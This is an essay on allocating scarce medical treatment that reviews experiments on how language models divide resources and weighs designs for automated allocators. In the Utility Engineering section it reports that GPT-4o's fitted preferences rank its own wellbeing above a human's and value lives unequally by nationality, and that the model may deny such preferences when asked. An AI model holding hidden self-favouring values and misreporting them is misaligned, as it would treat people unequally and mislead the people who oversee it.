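When a rule disadvantages a whole group, changing the rule makes more sense than correcting its effects through individual appeals. *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) describes such a change, which NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026. Children had come behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or older. Few children donate organs, so older children and teenagers often depend on a suitably sized adult heart. Urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. From the following week, suitable adult hearts would go to urgently ill children first, and the agency expected the number of child heart transplants to rise by a third.

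The change followed pressure from children's heart doctors, families and members of parliament. It is easy to defend, because children stand to gain more years, have lived fewer, and had been waiting much longer. Someone who rejects comparing life expectancies could still support it as a way to make waiting times more equal, but would then have to favour adults again if adults came to wait longer than children.

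But the new order doesn't increase the supply of hearts. Unless more people donate, or hospitals use hearts that they would previously have turned down, each additional transplant for a child means one fewer for an adult. Nobody can yet name the adults who will miss out. To judge whether the new rule is fair to them, the agency will have to track how many adults die waiting, as well as how many children the rule saves.

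## What language models do when asked to allocate

Unlike the liver formula, a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains no explicit rule for choosing between patients. It generates answers from patterns in a large amount of text, so researchers have to study how it allocates resources by giving it cases and counting its choices. In 2025 and 2026, different experiments suggested that models are utilitarian, that they tend to divide resources equally, and that they tend to choose at random. Much of this disagreement comes from the design of the experiments.

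### Sharing out tasks

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as allocators. Each model assigned quiz questions and maths problems, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. The study treated every task as a work opportunity that adds to the recipient's welfare. It grouped the tasks into 63 sequences of 50, so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence and giving everyone a turn meant fewer tasks done well.

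The benchmark scores an allocator on two measures and multiplies them:

*score = (1 − Gini coefficient) × (correct answers ÷ cost)*

Cost depends on the length of the recipients' answers. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. If *k* of the 12 recipients share the tasks equally and the others get none, the fairness part of the score is *k* ÷ 12. The typical model scored about 0.49 on fairness, about as unequal as dividing all the work equally among six recipients.

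| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
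| Rule: choose among those with the best results so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, because the models accept severe inequality for the sake of output. The results for the simple rules in the table make that conclusion hard to believe. Only five of the 20 models beat random choice on the combined score, and none beat the rule based on efficiency alone, which was also far more efficient than any model. Grok 4's allocations were less equal and less efficient than those made by choosing whoever had received the fewest tasks.

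The models may have aimed for high output and failed to achieve it. The efficiency rule used a running record of everyone's results, but each model could see only its three most recent turns. The researchers also told the models each recipient's public rating at the start, and some of the lowest-scoring models kept favouring highly rated recipients whose results were mediocre. Those models misjudged who performs well, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would do with accurate information.

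Allocating tasks to increase output would not be utilitarian in the usual sense, even if it succeeded. If every task adds the same amount to its recipient's welfare, any way of sharing out 50 tasks produces the same total welfare, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to another. Giving the work to the best performers increases correct answers per unit of cost, which is a different quantity from welfare. There is also little reason to think that a small language model benefits from receiving a maths problem.

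Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Across ten models, promising rewards for equal distribution or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and reduced efficiency. Threats raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.49 to 0.72, about as large as the gap between the lowest and highest fairness scores of the 20 models under the original instructions.

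### A kidney for one of two different patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first released in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave nine models 14 pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, in how much they drank before their diagnosis, or in how many people depended on them. Each model went through the set 60 times, and the researchers compared its choices with those of people who had seen the same pairs.

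When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed with the majority less when patients differed in how many dependents they had, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. Across all the pairs, 17% of human answers went against the human majority's choice, but only 0.2% to 6% of a model's answers went against the choice it made most often. If every hospital followed the same model, the same kind of patient would almost never be chosen, whereas doctors would sometimes disagree with each other.

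A second experiment combined age, drinking and general health. The 289 human participants tended to put age first, but could still favour an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. These two rules lead to opposite choices whenever the younger patient is the heavier drinker.

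The researchers then repeated the original 14 pairs with the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin fairly evenly across the pairs, while the models rarely chose it. Other third options, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference. Training models on people's answers made them choose the coin more often, but over 60% of those choices were in cases where the person had not wanted a toss.

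### A kidney for one of two patients who differ only in blame

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026), by three of that study's four authors, reports what looks like the opposite result. It tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the scenarios, Patient A had no harmful habits, while Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs but had stopped after the diagnosis. A doctor expected B to avoid relapse and to have the same recovery and life expectancy as A.

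The models chose "decide randomly" in 82.6% of trials, whereas 67.6% of people in an earlier study of the same cases gave the kidney to A. Yet when asked in a related set of cases whether B was responsible for the habit, the models averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale and people averaged 4.42. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models assess responsibility much as people do but refuse to use that assessment when allocating.

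That comparison is indirect, because the close match comes from cases that didn't ask who should get the kidney. In the cases that did, the models rated B's responsibility for the kidney failure at 3.89 on a seven-point scale, while people rated it at 5.17. They differed largely because the models' ratings depended on what B could have known. The models' average was 5.07 if B knew the risk and 2.08 if B had no easy way to find out, while people's ratings hardly changed. The fairest comparison therefore uses the cases where B knew the risk. In those cases, the models held B about as responsible as people did but still gave the kidney to A in only 24.2% of trials, so the gap remains.

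The models also rated the statement that it is unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit 5.6 out of seven on average, compared with 3.9 for people. This suggests that their answers don't fit the view that blame should affect treatment, but it doesn't show which other view they do fit. Someone who adds up QALYs would have no objection to a draw, because both patients would gain the same number of years, and neither would someone who thinks that lives cannot be compared.

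### Why the coin toss appeared in one study

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients. Those in the earlier study could differ in age and dependents, which give a model some basis for choosing, whereas those in the later study differed only in past behaviour. The most useful comparison is between cases where the patients differed only in drinking. In the earlier study, the models usually picked the lighter drinker. But the models were told nothing about the patients' prospects, so they may have taken drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. The later study ruled this out by making the prospects equal, and the preference largely disappeared.

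The later study's hip replacement cases partly fit this explanation. Smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing after surgery. With extended reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip trials, although it always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer treatment. Across all models, however, the difference between the three treatments was not statistically significant.

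The studies also tested different models, with only Llama 3.3 70B in both, so newer models may answer differently. The later study also asked about fairness and responsibility in the same conversation as the allocation. When the researchers asked each question separately, with no memory of earlier cases, the rate of random choice fell from 83% to 64%, so the surrounding questions accounted for part of the result, but not most of it.

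The label on the third option mattered less, as long as it still meant an equal chance. The researchers tested four versions on five models:

| Third option | How often the models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The last row weakens the researchers' claim that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedures. The models declined to choose more often than not, which gives neither patient a chance. Some of the random choices may reflect a tendency to avoid blaming anyone, which companies could have reinforced by training models not to give answers that look discriminatory.

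Hosseini and colleagues also examined the explanations that models wrote before answering. In 279 trials where a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, 97% of the explanations acknowledged B's responsibility and cited fairness. The researchers sorted the explanations with a keyword search they describe as coarse. An explanation that mentions fairness doesn't prove that fairness determined the choice, since a model can produce a plausible reason for an answer that had another cause.

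### Rare diseases and the meaning of equality

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case ended with two medically defensible options, and the model had to reply with a single letter. Each option had a label, not shown to the model, for the value it promoted, such as the patient's welfare, her autonomy, the avoidance of harm, or justice. GPT-4.1 wrote the cases, and reviewers with medical or biomedical backgrounds checked them.

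Every model chose justice more often than any other value, in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered it. Picking answers at random would give about 50%, so this is a moderate leaning at most. The researchers divided justice into priority for need, correcting disadvantage, equality and overall benefit. Most of the choices for justice were for equality, so they claim in their subtitle that models put equal distribution ahead of patient benefit.

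The result depends on an unusual definition of equality. The study defines equality in terms of whether a very expensive treatment, perhaps $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that refuses to fund the treatment therefore counts as favouring equality. But a health service that tries to maximise total QALYs would often refuse too, because the money could produce more health elsewhere. The study's category of overall benefit doesn't include this reason for refusing, because it concerns outcomes for people with rare diseases, such as whether a patient is likely to complete a drug trial. The models' choices suggest some willingness to deny one patient treatment to protect a budget, but they don't show whether the models favour equal shares or the largest total benefit.

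Zhao and colleagues also report an "authority bias". In the answers of three GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. But most committee cases offered a justice option and hardly any individual cases did, so the alternatives to autonomy differed between the two groups. The researchers didn't change the decision-maker while keeping the rest of the case the same, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from authority. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show that doctors would have chosen differently.

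### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) indirectly tested how models weigh different numbers of lives, which none of these patient experiments did. They repeatedly showed a model two descriptions of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the descriptions and pooled the answers to estimate how often the model preferred each one.

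They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these choices. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average *μ* with a variance *σ²*. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )*

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

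For lives in different countries, the researchers estimated the utility of several quantities and fitted a curve for each country:

*utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b*

The curves imply exchange rates. If two countries have the same slope, *a* = 1, but *b* is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there has the same utility as ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o's choices imply a rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also find that its choices rank its own wellbeing, measured in QALYs, above a middle-class American's. The model may answer that it has no such preferences when someone asks directly.

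If GPT-4o allocated resources at these rates, it would violate equal moral standing as plainly as the Seattle dialysis committee did. But the rates depend heavily on the curve. In the example, halving both slopes while keeping the gap at 2.3 would raise the rate from 10 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Small errors in the fitted utilities can also produce large errors in the rate, which would be about 5 to 1 if the true gap were 1.6 and about 20 to 1 if it were 3.0.

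The logarithm also builds in assumptions about aggregation. Going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from ten to 100, so each additional life counts for less. As long as the slope is positive, the curve rises without limit, so enough of one good always matches any amount of another. If the researchers applied the method to programme C, they would get some number of mild ailments that equals a death, even for a model that chose to prevent the death in every comparison tested. The method therefore cannot detect the view that some claims are too weak to count against a life.

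Pooling the two orders would also make a model that always answered "A" look indifferent between the two outcomes, although it had not compared them. The researchers do have evidence that the answers form a pattern. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. But on open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

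### Repeated answers and consistent principles

A model can answer the same question the same way every time without applying a consistent principle to similar questions. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested this by having three models reason as a utilitarian, a follower of moral rules, or someone concerned with good character. One of their topics was the conflict between fairness and efficiency. For each scenario and moral view, they posed three slightly different questions, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked every pair for contradictions. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the scenario and moral view.

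These figures are better grounds for caution about models' moral reasoning than for a precise estimate of it. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The three questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers could be reasonable. The translation into logic, which the researchers did with the help of another language model, could also add or remove contradictions.

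The other experiments also found that models give the same answer to a repeated question more reliably than they apply a principle. When Hosseini and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the typical model gave its most common rating 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. Yet asking the allocation question separately changed many of the models' choices. The evidence supports narrow generalisations, such as that many models favour younger patients and that recent ones rarely penalise a patient for past behaviour alone. It does not show that any model has a stable principle for allocating resources across different tasks.

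### Imaginary cases and real decisions

A hospital that used a language model to help allocate treatment would write its own instructions, supply medical records and decide whether staff could overrule the model. The experiments suggest that the instructions and records could matter as much as the choice of model. Dickerson et al. and Hosseini et al. both say that their cases leave out medical and legal constraints, and neither group claims to have tested a system ready for use. A model that always chooses a coin toss between two otherwise identical patients might never do so with real records, because patients differ in dozens of ways.

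The experiments are more useful as warnings about what to test. If changing only a patient's nationality alters a recommendation, the hospital has found a fault, whether or not anyone can calculate an exact exchange rate between lives. Researchers exposed the liver formula's error about cancer in the same way. But that formula uses 22 inputs, and testers can vary each one. With a language model, every word of the instructions and medical notes can affect the answer, so a hospital can test only a small sample of possible changes and would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated the model.

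## Which rule to build into an automated allocator

A hospital could avoid testing every wording by writing its own allocation rule and having a program apply it, as the liver service does. It would then have to state exactly what the program should maximise and what it must never do. Committee members can agree on a patient for different reasons, but a program needs one rule that also covers future patients.

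### Four designs and one set of numbers

Suppose three patients will die soon unless they share a limited supply of a drug. Grace is 10, Henry and Iris are 40, and all three have been healthy until now. The hospital can divide the drug in three ways, which give the patients these extra years in full health:

| Division | Grace | Henry | Iris | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 30 | 30 | 62 | 1,800 |
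| Q | 14 | 21 | 21 | 56 | 6,174 |
| R | 40 | 7 | 7 | 54 | 1,960 |

A program that maximises the sum of the gains chooses P, while one that maximises their product chooses Q. Economists call the product of the gains the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to model bargaining.

A program that does its best for whoever has the most to lose selects R, because Grace could gain 40 years and nobody else could gain more than 30. Nagel's rule of minimising the strongest objection also selects R. Compared with each patient's best option, Grace would get 38 fewer years under P and 26 fewer under Q, while Henry and Iris would each get 23 fewer under R.

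The last program maximises the sum within limits. It cannot leave anyone with less than five years if another division gives everyone at least five, and it chooses at random between permitted options whose totals are within 5% of the best. It therefore rejects P and gives Q and R an equal chance.

| Design | Drug | Three programmes | Objection it meets | Objection it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
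| Largest sum | P | C | Some people's interests count for less than others' | Small benefits can outweigh a life |
| Largest product | Q | No ranking | Distribution doesn't matter | Small benefits can outweigh a life |
| Strongest claim | R | A | One person bears a grave loss for others' minor gains | Numbers don't count |
| Limited sum | Q or R, by lot | A, if the limits exclude C | Some trades are unacceptable, and losers in close cases had no chance | The result depends on where the lines fall |

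The product is larger for Q than for P because Grace's gain becomes seven times as large while Henry's and Iris's each fall by 30%. The product also doesn't need a common unit of welfare, a problem that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. If the hospital doubled all of Grace's numbers, the sum would be largest for R instead of P, but the product would still be largest for Q.

The product depends instead on the hospital's choice of zero point. If the hospital multiplies the patients' total lifetime years instead of their gains, Grace's figures become 12, 24 and 50, the others' become 70, 61 and 47, and R has the largest product. The sum would still favour P, because the years the patients have already lived add the same amount to every option.

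Each of the three programmes leaves somebody with no gain, so the product of gains is zero for all of them. Multiplying lifetime totals instead would avoid this. That gives the same ranking as the logarithm in the earlier table, which puts B first but would put C first if C helped enough people.

A designer could also let the program choose by lottery and multiply everyone's expected gains. If A, B and C have chances *a*, *b* and *c*, the product is

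*(40a) × (18b)² × (0.005c)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰*

The sizes of the gains multiply the result by a constant, so the best chances depend only on the number of people in each programme. They are 1/10,003 for A, 2/10,003 for B and 10,000/10,003 for C. With only A and B, this is the proportional lottery, with chances of 1/3 and 2/3. When C is included, the dying patients have almost no chance, because a person who would gain less than two days of full health counts as much as one who would gain 40 years.

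The strongest-claim design protects Grace, but it would still choose R if a hundred more patients stood to lose as much as Henry. The limited sum can consider how many people are affected and still exclude C if its instructions forbid weighing mild ailments against lives. The instructions can also forbid the program to consider nationality or social worth, or to take a ventilator from a patient who is using it. These limits fit the idea that dignity restricts how an allocator may treat people but does not settle every choice.

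But small changes near a limit can have large effects. If P gave Grace five years instead of two, the program would accept it and choose it outright. If someone found a new division with a total of 57, R would fall just outside the 5% margin and Grace would lose her chance of 40 years. Limits that depend on which claims compete also bring back the consistency problems of limited aggregation.

### When people prefer the product

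Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose between the sum and the product without naming either. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, which would, for example, shorten journeys to appointments or add years of life for three equally large groups. They picked the "best compromise". In the main set of cases, each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, the answers were:

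| Chart shown with the numbers | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 (17%) |
| Areas, which represent the sum | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volumes, which represent the product | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 (11%) |

Even the chart that made the sum easy to see increased support for the product. Participants probably understood the proposals better with a chart. When one proposal was best under both rules, 42% of participants without a chart chose it, compared with 73% of those who saw areas.

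With three equal groups and only those three values, the rules disagree only when one proposal gives every group 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third 1. Most participants therefore gave up about a quarter of the total benefit to avoid leaving one group with almost nothing. That choice fits maximising the product, but it fits equally well with a preference for equal shares or for maximising the smallest benefit. Moore and colleagues found the same tendency with numbers drawn at random from 1 to 101, and report that participants also preferred the product to Rawls's rule of maximising the smallest benefit.

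The sum, the product and Rawls's rule are points on one scale. For a number *α* that measures aversion to inequality, the program maximises

*Σ w¹⁻ᵅ ÷ (1 − α), or Σ ln(w) when α = 1*

where *w* is each person's welfare. Setting *α* to 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the product, and ever larger values approach Rawls's rule. The prioritarian functions from the earlier table are on this scale too, with the square root at ½ and −1/*w* at 2. A designer who rejects the plain sum therefore still has to pick a number, and a survey in which most people choose 51 for everyone can't say which.

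The experiment gives even less guidance on rescues. Every group received at least 1, because the product works poorly below that. The word "compromise" suggests that everybody should get something, which is impossible when a hospital has one indivisible liver. Moore and colleagues call the product contractualist because it comes from a theory of agreement, but it combines the interests of many people, which Scanlon's contractualism excludes.

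### Whether to satisfy stated preferences

Counting votes for a rule is also a way of adding up preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't simply maximise the total satisfaction of people's stated preferences, because that total may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable.

People adapt their preferences to what they can get. A patient who has gone without care for years may ask for little, so a program that satisfied requests would give her little. People also form preferences by applying their values in a particular context, so what someone says in a survey about kidneys may not show what she would think about ventilators. The majority may also prefer to exclude a minority. In surveys that Savulescu describes, members of the public preferred to save people without disabilities. Adding up those preferences would count the wish to put disabled patients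 last as a reason to do so.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it shows how to combine people's utilities but doesn't show that stated preferences measure their welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For systems that affect many people, they recommend that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards suited to the system's role. A transplant program would then follow agreed standards of fair allocation instead of trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

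The proposal gives patients a say in the rule, but it leaves open how much agreement is enough. If every patient had a veto, A's patient and B's patients could each block a rule that favoured the other side. If a majority could decide, it might again exclude a minority. Stated preferences are still useful evidence, since a patient usually knows more than an official about how much her pain matters to her.

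### Learning the weights from a survey

Some researchers have tried to learn an allocation rule from the public's choices. An early example concerned kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. A program searches for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several combinations may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgements to break the ties.

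They first asked 100 people online which facts about patients should matter. Age came first, with 80 people in favour of using it, though the researchers had mentioned it as an example. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70, had drunk rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers gave each type of patient a score *p* so that

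*chance that a person chooses i over j = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)*

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236. The formula therefore predicts that, between these two, 81% of people (1 ÷ 1.236) would choose the healthy patient. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

These scores measure how widely people agree, not how strong a patient's claim is. If everyone thought one patient should have slightly more priority than another, everyone would choose her and the gap in scores would be enormous. Freedman and colleagues say their scores don't show that saving the healthy patient is over four times as important as saving the one with cancer. They also hadn't asked people whether two favoured patients should outweigh three others, so they used the scores only to break ties.

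In simulations of five years of daily matching, the usual program and the new one each matched about 62% of patients. But the new program matched the public's favourite type of patient nearly twice as often as its least favourite. The difference mostly affected patients and donors with blood types that are hard to match. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. So even a very weak preference, used only to break ties, can greatly reduce some people's chances. Drawing lots would have avoided this without reducing the number of transplants in any round.

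Freedman and colleagues offered the method as a demonstration and didn't recommend their weights for real patients. They left out race, which most people considered an unacceptable factor, but noted that hidden bias could remain.

### What the scores leave out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation to find out whether models of this kind reflect how people reason. Half the participants counted some facts only beyond a threshold, or in another way that a simple weighted sum would miss. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, when they thought the risk of dying on dialysis rose. Others cared whether a patient had children to support, but not how many.

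Participants could also give the same answer for different reasons. Some favoured the patients who had waited longest because they thought those patients needed a kidney most urgently, and others because they thought it was those patients' turn. A model trained on their choices would treat the two groups alike, although they would disagree about a very sick patient who had just joined the list. Some people counted past drinking because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible. If doctors are sure the patient has stopped drinking, only the second reason still applies.

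Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that fairness and blame for past conduct don't fit easily into models that assign each outcome a utility. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. The interviews show that a model can predict people's choices without capturing their reasons, but 20 interviews are too few to establish how common any of these views are.

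A more complex model could include thresholds, but its designer would have to decide which ones to keep. Participants sometimes ignored small differences to make a hard comparison manageable, and a computer doesn't need that shortcut. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systems that imitate human judgements may copy the limits of human attention and reasoning. Someone who ignores a two-month difference in waiting time may be saving effort, or may think that such a small difference should never decide who lives. A designer can't tell which from that person's choices alone.

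### Combining public attitudes with ethical theory

Savulescu proposes checking public attitudes against ethical theories, a process he calls collective reflective equilibrium. Researchers collect people's judgements about cases and compare them with what several theories imply. Where a judgement conflicts with a theory, they revise one or the other until the two fit. He then sets out the result as a series of steps that anyone can inspect and amend, and that a computer could follow.

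His example, which he developed with Dominic Wilkinson, is a procedure for allocating ventilators. Its mandatory first step aims to save as many people as possible, based on how much ventilation improves each patient's chance of survival and how long she will need it. These two factors can conflict. In six weeks, a ventilator can treat either one patient who needs all six or three who need two each. If treatment gives the first patient an 80% chance of survival and the other three a 40% chance each, treating the first saves 0.8 lives on average, while treating the other three saves 1.2.

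If there still aren't enough ventilators, the hospital can add further steps, such as a lottery, priority for the young, or a comparison of QALYs. This resembles the limited sum, with the number of lives saved as the first total. Public attitudes are also consistent with using a lottery when claims are nearly equal. In the surveys Savulescu cites, people became significantly more willing to toss a coin only when patients were very similar, for example with survival chances of 49% and 51%.

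John Harris thinks public preferences should have no role in such decisions, and called settling who lives by a survey "outrageous in the extreme". Savulescu accepts that a preference needs moral reasons behind it, but answers that philosophers don't agree on a theory that could replace public input. Requiring preferences to have support from a theory lets him reject popular prejudices, but he admits that it isn't clear how to decide which should give way when a theory and a public attitude conflict.

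He defends saving the greater number partly because utilitarianism and contractualism both support it. Their agreement provides less support than it seems to, because the two theories make nearly the same calculation. His contractualism relies on the choice of a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone affected. As in Harsanyi's argument, that person favours the largest sum of welfare. Agreement from Scanlon's contractualism, which compares individual objections, would be more informative.

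### An uncertain objective

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't maximise any single objective with certainty. He relies on theorems from population ethics, which show that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy at once a few judgements that each seem hard to deny.

A well-known example begins with a million very happy people. Adding another million whose lives are good but less happy seems to make things no worse. Making everyone equally happy, while slightly raising total happiness, then seems an improvement. Yet many people think the result, two million moderately happy people, is worse than the original million. A program that ranks all three outcomes must contradict at least one of these judgements, and it will do so every time it applies the ranking.

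These theorems mostly concern how many people should exist, whereas a hospital's patients already exist. But a similar conflict can arise within a fixed group. For example, limited aggregation makes three circular judgements about patients with mild, moderate and severe impairments, so no ranking can satisfy them all.

Eckersley suggests giving the program an uncertain objective, such as a set of possible rankings with a probability for each. The conflict remains, but this approach shows how much uncertainty is needed. If *n* judgements form a circle, every ranking violates at least one of them, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. In the example with three groups of patients, that probability is at least one in three.

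The program could also leave some options unranked. Suppose it ranks one division of the drug above another only when the sum, the product and the strongest-claim rule all give that ranking. It would reject a division that gave Grace one year and the others 20 each, because P is better for everyone. But it couldn't choose between P, Q and R, because the three rules don't all give the same ranking for any pair. Eckersley considers having the program ask a person, choose at random or do nothing in such cases, and admits that none of these is ideal.

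The obvious reply is that somebody still has to decide. Savulescu makes the general point that "ethical decisions are inescapable", and that people who could have acted are responsible for the consequences of doing nothing. If a program waits because its objective is uncertain, Grace, Henry and Iris all die, which is worse under every candidate rule.

This is a strong objection to doing nothing, but not to being uncertain, because a program can recognise that the rules disagree and still draw lots between P, Q and R. If each option had an equal chance, Grace could expect 18.7 more years and the others 19.3 each, which is more even than any single division. But after the draw, one of them may still have only two years left. The hospital could ask a doctor to choose instead, but the doctor would face the same three options and need a reason to prefer one.

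## Whether a person is owed a human decision

Suppose the fund has found the right rule, and the rule favours programme B. Software applies the rule without error and sends a refusal to the patient in programme A. An official applying the same rule would have refused her too, so she can't complain about the result. She may still think that a person should have made the decision.

### A justification addressed to her

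The best argument on her side has three premises:

1. An allocator that refuses someone help must, to respect her, give her a justification addressed to her.
2. Only someone who can weigh her case and answer for the result can give such a justification.
3. A machine can do neither.

If these claims are true, the fund wrongs her by leaving the decision to a program, no matter how good the program's rule is. Her complaint is about who decides, so it doesn't depend on Kant's claim that her worth is beyond price.

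Many critics of aggregation accept something like the demand for a justification. Steuwer, for example, thinks an allocator owes one to everyone it fails to save. But an allocator can justify its decision to someone without saying much about her. If the fund draws lots, it can tell the loser only that the draw was fair and that she lost, yet many people regard a lottery as especially respectful. The fund seems to owe her a reason for using this procedure on people in her position, and some assurance that it used the procedure correctly. It can give her both in a letter, whether a person or a program applied the rule.

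### Officials who follow rules

One objection to the premise about weighing her case is that officials also follow rules. A clerk who adds up points on a form and refuses everyone below 60 doesn't weigh anyone's case. If he doesn't wrong the people he refuses, it is hard to see how a program that does the same addition could wrong them.

The clerk can, however, notice that a case is not one the rule was meant to cover, and ask his manager about it. This advantage is real but easy to overrate. Surgeons handled every offer under the British liver formula, yet its error about cancer patients lasted more than four years. The advantage also supports only having someone review unusual cases, with the power to stop the process, which is much less than having a person make every decision.

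A machine may be able to weigh a case. A language model can process a patient's letter, and in the kidney experiments models assessed blame much as people did when the patient had known the risk. A stronger version of the argument is that a machine doesn't understand what a refusal means to the patient. A doctor knows what it is to fear death, and a patient refused by someone who understands her loss has that loss acknowledged.

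Patients have good reason to want that acknowledgement. But a doctor who breaks the news can give it without having made the decision, and many human decision-makers don't give it. The committees that reject drugs for the NHS never meet most of the patients affected. If refusing someone without personal acknowledgement were always wrong, those committees would wrong nearly everyone who needed the drug, and replacing them with a program would not add a new wrong.

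### Answering for the result

An institution can answer for a program's mistakes, even though the program can't apologise, resign or pay damages. Institutions already answer for decisions whose makers have retired or died. When a hospital's doctor makes a mistake, the hospital can reopen the case, compensate the patient and change its practice, and it could do the same when a program makes the mistake.

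This reply succeeds only if someone at the institution knows enough to give an answer and has the authority to act on it. Sarah Meredith's problem was that nobody who dealt with her could answer for her liver score. Having a human calculate it by hand would not have helped.

A defender of automation can also argue that consistent treatment is a form of respect. In the kidney experiments, people disagreed with each other much more often than a model departed from its own usual choice. A patient refused because she happened to get a stricter doctor has a reasonable complaint, and a program would remove the reason for it.

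A consistent program repeats its mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a patient. If she applies to all three, the chance that all of them wrongly refuse her is 0.1%. If all three use the same program and it treats her the same way each time, the chance is 10%. She therefore has a reason to want an independent second review. A different program might provide one, but a person is more likely to question whether the rule should apply to her.

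The argument does not establish a right to a human decision in every case. It gives stronger support to a right to reach a person who can explain, reconsider and reverse a decision. When that person has to be available depends on whether a later correction would still help. Someone whose benefit payment is late can get the arrears, but a patient who dies during an appeal can't get the treatment. Where delay could be fatal, a human check after a refusal may come too late to help, so the case for one beforehand is much stronger.

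### How people react to machine decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Across the first six, participants were averse to machines making driving, legal, medical and military decisions with moral stakes. Dinerstein's *Moral Judgments Are Better Left To Humans Not Machines* describes the medical case as surgery to correct paralysis, with a 5% risk of death, and the military case as a drone attack that would injure or kill civilians. In two of the studies, participants were averse even when the decision had turned out well.

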